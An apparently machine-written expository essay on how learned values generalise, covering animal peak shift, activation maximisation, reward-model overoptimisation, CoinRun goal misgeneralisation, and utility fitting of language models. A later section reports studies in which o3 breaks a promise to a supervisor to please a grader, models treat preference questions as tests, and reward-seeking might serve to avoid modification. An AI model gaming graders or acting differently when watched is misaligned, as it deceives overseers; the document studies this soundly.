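| Wavelength (nm) | E | I | E − I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| 540 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 550 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 560 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 570 | 60 | 55 | 5 |

Moving from 550 to 540 nanometres lowers the bird's tendency to respond by 10 and its tendency to hold back by 15, so it pecks more at 540. Each tendency is strongest at the colour that produced it, but the bird pecks most at a colour different from both.

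Subtraction predicts the direction of the shift but not the strength of the response. The highest net value in the table is 50, whereas a bird trained only at 550 nanometres would reach 100. But Hanson's birds pecked faster at their new peak than birds trained only at 550 nanometres did at that wavelength.

The peak also depends on the animal generalising by similarity. Livesey and McLaren describe a shift from generalising by physical similarity to generalising by a rule that can be put into words. Someone who has learned "the greener light is correct" might choose the greener of any two lights, however far both were from the training colours. The same training could therefore produce a preference that peaks near the training colours or one that keeps rising as the lights get greener.

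### Activation maximisation

Hanson had to try one colour after another. With a neural network, researchers can calculate how each part of the input affects a score and search for the extremes directly. This technique is called activation maximisation. It looks for the input that makes one unit of a trained network respond as strongly as possible, such as the unit that scores how likely an image is to show a dog. It has five steps:

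1. Keep the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, fixed.
2. Start with a plain grey image or random noise.
3. Calculate the gradient of the unit's score, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the score stops rising.

If s(x) is the score of image x and η is a small step size, each round replaces x with

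x + η∇s(x)

This is gradient ascent. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, but it keeps the images fixed and changes the weights.

The four-cell world shows why the search can end at an impossible arrangement. If each cell holds a number from 0 (for B) to 1 (for A), the plain count is the sum of the four numbers, and raising any of them by a small amount raises the count by the same amount. Starting at 0.5 in every cell, with a step size of 0.1, the search reaches AAAA after five rounds. The law against adjacent As doesn't prevent this, because it isn't part of the score.

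The penalised count becomes

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄)

From the same starting point, the middle cells fall to 0 because each has two neighbours, and the outer cells then rise to 1. The search ends at ABBA, which is legal. Someone with access to the formulas can therefore tell the two utilities apart in a few rounds.

Image classifiers often behave more like the plain count. Training rewards a classifier for labelling photographs correctly but does little to directly constrain its scores for the enormous number of other possible images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers and each weight has a size of 0.01. Changing one number by the full 255 raises the score by at most 2.55, but changing every number by 1, each in the direction that increases the score, raises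 it by about 1,505. A pattern too faint for a person to notice can therefore affect the score more than a visible object.

Without further constraints, the results tend to look like coloured static, or eyes and snouts repeated across the picture at different sizes and angles. A dog's snout raises the score, and a second snout may raise it again, even though no dog has two. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used gradient ascent and evolutionary search to make images that people could not recognise, but that networks trained on photographs often labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

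A screen can display these pictures, but the scene they seem to show, with its two-snouted dogs and inconsistent perspective, can't exist. To get more recognisable pictures, researchers often penalise noise or search only among images that resemble photographs. Because these constraints favour realism, a realistic result is not evidence that the unit itself responds more strongly to realistic dogs.

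### Over-optimising reward models

A more practical version of the problem arises with reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when the chatbot's training goes too far. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between answers and treated its scores as the correct ones.

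Gao and colleagues used two ways of raising the proxy's score. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R followed these curves:

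Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method, and a score of 0 is the original model's average. Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 148 answers. It returns to 0 at d = 4, so the answer the proxy scores highest out of 24 million would be no better on average than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000.

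Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, the true score would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point on the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different form or that something else must be wrong. For example, the proxy may agree with the gold model on ordinary answers but not on extreme ones.

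Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on preference data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too, with the chatbot's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as an answer's length, rather as the chicks relied on stripes. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation.

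Over-optimisation was still a concern in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, can reduce the damage. Their own question was how much more preference data would help. They proved that M comparisons can't raise the average true score by more than

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

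where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the limit on the divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats the true scores as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and reveal nothing about any others. The best that anyone can do is to find the highest of those 2pM scores, and the highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as their number grows.

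Real reward models learn something about answers they haven't seen, so Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments. A gold model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. On new prompts, the researchers recorded each proxy's highest gold score at any n up to 8,192. These peaks rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

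If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40 per cent. Doubling the gain would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. More data therefore lets developers optimise only a little further before the true score suffers. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the limit on divergence only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

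These experiments show that a score can be reliable for typical answers but misleading for rare ones, and that optimisation selects the rare ones. They don't show that reward models value impossible things, because every answer was physically possible. The original model could have produced any of the best-of-n answers by chance, though some were very unlikely. Gao and Aouad both used a gold model in place of people, so it also remains uncertain how closely the curves would match human judgements.

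### Errors of recognition or preferences

One reply to all this evidence is that the peaks are recognition errors. A chick may want food and mistake the rod for something that provides it, without liking striped rods themselves.

Tinbergen and Perdeck explained the preference for the rod by suggesting that a chick crouching in the nest might first see its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks thinner and the red patch longer. Ross-Smith found little support for this, since the card model of the underside got 16.2 pecks, no more than the side view. There is better evidence that chicks take the rod for food. According to Ross-Smith, a 1981 study by Conover and Miller found that chicks made peeping calls at models of heads but were relatively silent with rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Young gulls' prey includes thin, reddish, segmented worms, and Ross-Smith's chicks chose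 food items that shared these features with the rod. But Ross-Smith couldn't rule out that the response is a by-product of the nervous system.

Peak shift could be a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose the 550 and 560 nanometre lights are equally common, and a pigeon's perception of each has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 nanometres. If a light looks like 550 nanometres to the pigeon, the probability that it is the rewarded one is 62 per cent. If it looks like 540, the probability is 82 per cent. A bird that cared only about food would then have a reason to peck more at 540. (This doesn't explain why pecking falls again at still shorter wavelengths, where the probability would be even higher.)

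The reply is most convincing for networks. A classifier's "dog" unit is trained to detect dogs, so a high score for static is a wrong answer. Similarly, a reward model predicts which answer people would prefer, so a high score for an answer they would dislike is a false prediction.

Mistaken identity is a weaker explanation for choices between mates. Female widowbirds favour males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, and they need not have mistaken these males for anything else. People can also enjoy an exaggerated figure in a painting while knowing that it is paint. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has suggested that supernormal responses give art some of its appeal. If he is right, an exaggerated stimulus can still produce the strongest response when it is recognized for what it is, and it is then natural to call that response a preference.

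Researchers could separate the two by letting the agent learn what the artificial thing is. A chick that wants only food should lose interest in a rod that never feeds it. Ten Cate's chicks did lose interest in the model they saw most often, but this is weak evidence of a corrected mistake, because animals also get used to things they like.

Neither interpretation implies caring in the action sense. The chicks pecked at rods that someone held in front of them, and nothing suggests that they would have looked for one. Classifiers and reward models don't plan or act, so the researchers had to find the stimuli by optimisation. But a reward model's errors can affect an agent that does act. A chatbot in training is rewarded for whatever answers the reward model overrates, and this affects its behaviour in the same way whether we call the high score a mistake or a preference. This doesn't show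 that the chatbot would pursue such answers as a goal, competently and in new situations.

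## Experiments on what trained agents and language models value in new situations

Researchers can find out what a trained agent values, in the action sense, by changing its surroundings and watching what it pursues. The first such experiments used simple video games. Later ones used language models, which can also answer questions about outcomes they could never observe.

### The coin and the end wall

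Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a game called CoinRun, in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles and earned a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin lay beside the wall at the end of the level, so the agent would earn the same reward whether it aimed to get the coin, reach the wall or go right. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end of the level.

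The researchers then trained more agents, each with the coin placed randomly on some share of the levels. Doing this on only 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coin over part of the level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then find coins anywhere in the whole level. A few levels where the possible goals differed were more useful than any number where they agreed, just as seeing one illegal string would separate the two counts in the four-cell world.

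An agent that only runs right will still hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 standard levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To estimate the effect of accidents, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often their agent would have missed an invisible coin. It missed the real coin slightly less often, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

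The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic is the part of this agent closest to a learned evaluation. Langosco and colleagues compared its scores for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The scores were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

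To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's score peaked just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, and then fell. So the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

Being beyond the wall was impossible under the laws of the training levels, so this experiment did include something unphysical. The critic gave the impossible position a score, as a network will for any image, and the actor went there even though the score was lower, so this agent's evaluation was a poor guide to its behaviour. The researchers did not measure how the critic valued the separate parts of the scene, so we can't tell whether its score for the impossible position came from how it valued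 those parts.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether an agent in a new situation is pursuing a goal at all. The test compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following fixed instructions. In a small grid, they considered an agent that went to the place where its goal used to be. Its path was about 8 million times as probable if it was pursuing a goal as if it was following fixed instructions. Fixed instructions better explained the path of another agent, which had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

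### Colour, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers later moved it, the agent went to the corner anyway. They also tried varying the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The agent continued to rely on the corner until that region was quite large, presumably because going there still brought it close to the cheese.

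In a second maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 trials that counted. Colour is the most basic feature that any of these agents followed, and the closest to a building block. However, the agent had learned to value a whole, the yellow line, and the test showed which of its features mattered more. The claim about building blocks concerns the reverse process, in which an agent starts by valuing parts and comes to value wholes.

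A third agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and it earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and the agent learned to value keys, which were only a means to the reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

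A corner of the screen also showed pictures of the keys the agent was carrying. Occasionally the agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures, which it could never do. It may have mistaken them for keys in the maze, as the gull chicks may have mistaken the striped rod for food.

*Goal misgeneralisation* experiments have since become much larger. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. They found that salient features drive generalisation. This is consistent with the behaviour of the agent that followed colour, but salient features need not be basic. For example, a wall or a key is made up of many pixels, and the direction "right" is not an object.

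### Deep values and surface preferences

Language models face a similar problem when they infer what a person wants from that person's choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, these doctors all practise family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants either good explanations or family doctors.

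The benchmark is designed to create such coincidences. In each trial, a model reads about a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI tools. For instance, the user might always choose a formal tool that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. The model must then predict whether the user will choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

Ashkinaze and colleagues took eleven deep values, such as justice, benevolence and tradition, from a philosopher's list of moral duties and a psychologist's theory of basic values. For the surface preferences, they asked people to rate pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address, and kept 20 pairs that seemed shallow and had no obviously better side.

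A little algebra shows why the examples can't settle the answer. Suppose that the user's liking for a tool is the sum of a number for its value and a number for its style. Let a be the extra liking for avoiding harm over justice, and b the extra liking for formal over informal writing. The examples then show only that

a + b > 0

while the user will choose the informal tool that avoids harm if

a − b > 0

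The user follows the value if a is 3 and b is 1, and the style if a is 1 and b is 3. Both users would have made the same choices in the examples, however many there were, so the model's prediction depends on which kind of feature it tends to give more weight.

Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta gave 104,725 usable answers. The models followed the deep value 30 per cent of the time, and every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Giving a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference.

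| Family | Smaller models | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash-Lite: 34% | Flash: 40% |
| GPT-4o | Mini: 27% | GPT-4o: 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | Nano: 35%, Mini: 23% | GPT-4.1: 24% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion parameters: 37% | 70 billion parameters: 24% |

Larger models did no better overall. The smaller model followed the value more often in three of the five comparisons by Ashkinaze and colleagues, and the average difference was about 7 percentage points. The particular value mattered more than model size, as models followed tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, 42 per cent.

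Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the overall rate only to 33 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so their main difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices.

These rates are not error rates, because nothing in the examples makes the value the right answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues also told people what the user valued and asked them to predict choices. People picked the option that matched the value in 91 per cent of trials, but because they had been told the value, this doesn't show how people would do on the models' task. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

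The benchmark measures what a model predicts someone else will choose, which may differ from what the model would prefer. It tests new combinations of familiar parts, since the model is never shown the user choosing an informal tool that avoids harm. However, every combination is possible, and the model isn't told how much the user likes each part separately. The result shows how models choose between correlated features, but it is little evidence of whether they would extend values to structures that can't exist.

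### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can also ask language models about their own preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, the discovery of a new species in the Amazon and an asteroid causing global devastation. A language model could never observe most of these directly. The researchers asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions.

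They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their statistical method treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

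The fitted utilities predicted the answers of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had more decisive preferences and violated transitivity less often, and for the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity too, again more accurately in larger models.

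This is good evidence that language models can rank outcomes far outside their own experience, at least when asked. But it isn't evidence that the rankings come from values the models place on the parts of each outcome, because the method gives each description its own number and would fit equally well if a model had judged every outcome separately.

Further tests compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of the possible results. The two were closer in larger models. The same was true of uncertain events. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning. Jeffrey's averaging formula requires this. But the candidates are alternatives, since only one can win, unlike the bricks in a tower, which are all present together.

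Quantities are closer to the combination rules discussed earlier. For N units of something, such as lives saved in a particular country, the utilities often fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

Going from 10 units to 20 then adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If a is positive, the curve never reaches a maximum, and it gives a value even to numbers of people too large for the universe to hold. But the researchers fitted the curve to a limited range of quantities, and a model's real preferences might level off beyond it.

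The remaining test measured whether models value things as a means to something else. In each of 20 scenarios, two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. For example, one might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations more closely matched their likely results. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, the match disappeared.

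One explanation is that the models valued each starting situation by what they predicted would really happen, and gave little weight to what the scenario stipulated. This would make it harder to measure how a language model values impossible structures. When asked about the 29-point tower, a model might assign a low value to the heap of bricks it predicts and never evaluate the standing tower.

The fitted utilities also may not be stable when the question changes. Suppose a model answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Combining the two orders gives each outcome half of the answers, so the fitted utilities show the model as indifferent. That may be a fair summary, but it hides that the order determined which outcome the model picked each time.

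Different wording can even reverse the conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that a model may deny having such a preference when asked directly, but they regard the choices as revealing its underlying values. A sceptic could reply that the model has no settled view and that each kind of question produces a different answer. We can't tell from the choices alone who is right. A stronger test would check whether utilities from one wording predict the answers to another, or what the model does when it has something to lose.

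Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions without fixed options, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities predict more than just forced choices. But a model gives up nothing by naming a painting, and the later study of seven language models described at the start found a gap between the models' orderly rankings and their behaviour.

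### Goals that survive varied training

A language model may also recognise a question about its preferences as a test and give the answer it thinks the evaluator wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report several examples, including one from GPT-5.5, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They therefore changed what models believed and measured the effect on behaviour.

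Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please the grader, the automated process that scores their work, even when users or developers want something else. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

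The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model. Both came from a period of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

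Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when they averaged the results of 14 coding evaluations. The invented preferences included matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training progressed, o3 increasingly sided with the grader. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased the average effect of the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

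The yellow gem attracted an agent through its colour, but a grader's approval is abstract, and a model has to infer what the grader wants. In this experiment, the late version of o3 often broke its promise in order to satisfy a false preference that existed only in invented documents. This behaviour is a real counterpart to the example of the person who tries to please ghosts.

The comparison also suggests what might go wrong without a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval a model has been tracking is then undefined, so its behaviour is no longer tied to what its developers want. They also note that a model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. Their measurements don't distinguish between these motives.

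*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

In CoinRun, more varied training helped because going right failed to earn the reward on some levels. Varied training is less effective at removing reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn high rewards in every environment, and so will a model that does what its developers want. Adding environments distinguishes the two models only when the grader's judgement differs from the developers' intentions, and then training favours the model that follows the grader.

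Varied training might encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate after training that was diverse enough.

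As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a model can earn rewards in each environment either through a habit that works only there or by asking what the grader wants, which works everywhere. At first, each habit is 1,000 times as likely as asking about the grader. Training lasts 20 rounds, split equally between the environments, and each round doubles the weight of the two strategies that work in that round's environment.

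| Environments | Doublings for each habit | Doublings for asking about the grader | Final odds of asking about the grader against a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | About 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | About 33 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | About 262 to 1 |

Every row uses the same total amount of training, so with more environments each habit gets less practice, while the general strategy benefits from every round. Following the developers' intentions would benefit just as much if it also worked in every environment. Variety therefore favours general goals over narrow ones, but it doesn't determine which general goal a model acquires.

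This gives some support to the idea that trained systems will have goals that apply far beyond their training, since a goal that works in many environments is likely to apply to new ones. But the experiments on o3 and the theory of varied training, like the coin experiments, concern goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. They don't address the process described in the claim, in which an agent starts with values on parts and then combines them.

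### Testing parts and impossible wholes

None of these experiments teaches an agent the values of separate parts and then tests it on a whole that is impossible under the laws of its world. The gull experiments measured the effects of single features and of a rod that combined them, but the rod was physically possible and the chicks' responses were largely innate. The work on kernel models tested learned values on new combinations, but not on ones the learner had reason to think impossible.

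A longer version of the four-cell world would be enough for such an experiment. A row of eight cells has 256 possible strings, of which 55 have no adjacent As. The experiment could have four stages:

1. Reward an agent for single letters, with 1 point for an A and nothing for a B.
2. Train it on 40 of the 55 legal rows, with a reward equal to the number of As, so that it can learn to add up the values.
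3. Let it try to place an A next to another A, and have a B appear every time. Check that it has learned to predict this.
4. Show it finished rows that it has never seen, both legal and illegal, and record the scores from its critic.

The third stage matters because an agent can't learn that something is impossible just by never seeing it. The fourth stage requires the researchers to edit the game, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. If the agent had to build the illegal row itself, it would expect to fail, and a low score might reflect only that expectation.

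| Possible result | Score for ABABABAB, a legal row left out of training | Score for AAAAAAAA, an illegal row |
|---|---|---|
| Values extend to impossible rows | About 4 | About 8 |
| Unfamiliar rows get low scores | Well below 4 | Well below 8 |
| Knowing the law lowers the score | About 4 | Well below 8 |

The last result could also arise because AAAAAAAA is less like the training rows than ABABABAB is. To check this, a second group of agents could train on the same 40 rows but never try to place two As together. If they gave AAAAAAAA a higher score than the first group did, knowledge of the law would probably explain the difference. Rows such as AABBBBBB would also be useful because they are illegal but contain only two As, so the predicted score lies within the range that the agent saw in training.

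High scores for illegal rows would show a preference only in the evaluative sense. To test for caring in the action sense, the researchers could add a switch that suspends the law but takes 1 point from the agent. Using it would raise the best possible total from 4 to 7, after the deduction. If the switch worked only with probability q, and the agent could still build the best legal row when it failed, the switch would be worth using when q is above a quarter, because the expected gain of 4q points would then exceed the 1-point deduction. The agent would have to learn about the switch in rows without any As, so that training never rewarded it for building an illegal row. The scores and the behaviour might not agree, as with the CoinRun agent, whose actor ran past the place its critic valued most.

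A version for language models would take less work. Researchers could invent some building blocks, fit utilities to a model's choices between single blocks and between stable towers, and use them to predict its choices between towers that couldn't stand. They would have to state clearly in the questions that these towers do stand. Even then, the predictions could match the choices because the model was trained on a great deal of text about impossible objects, a problem that a small agent trained from scratch would not have.
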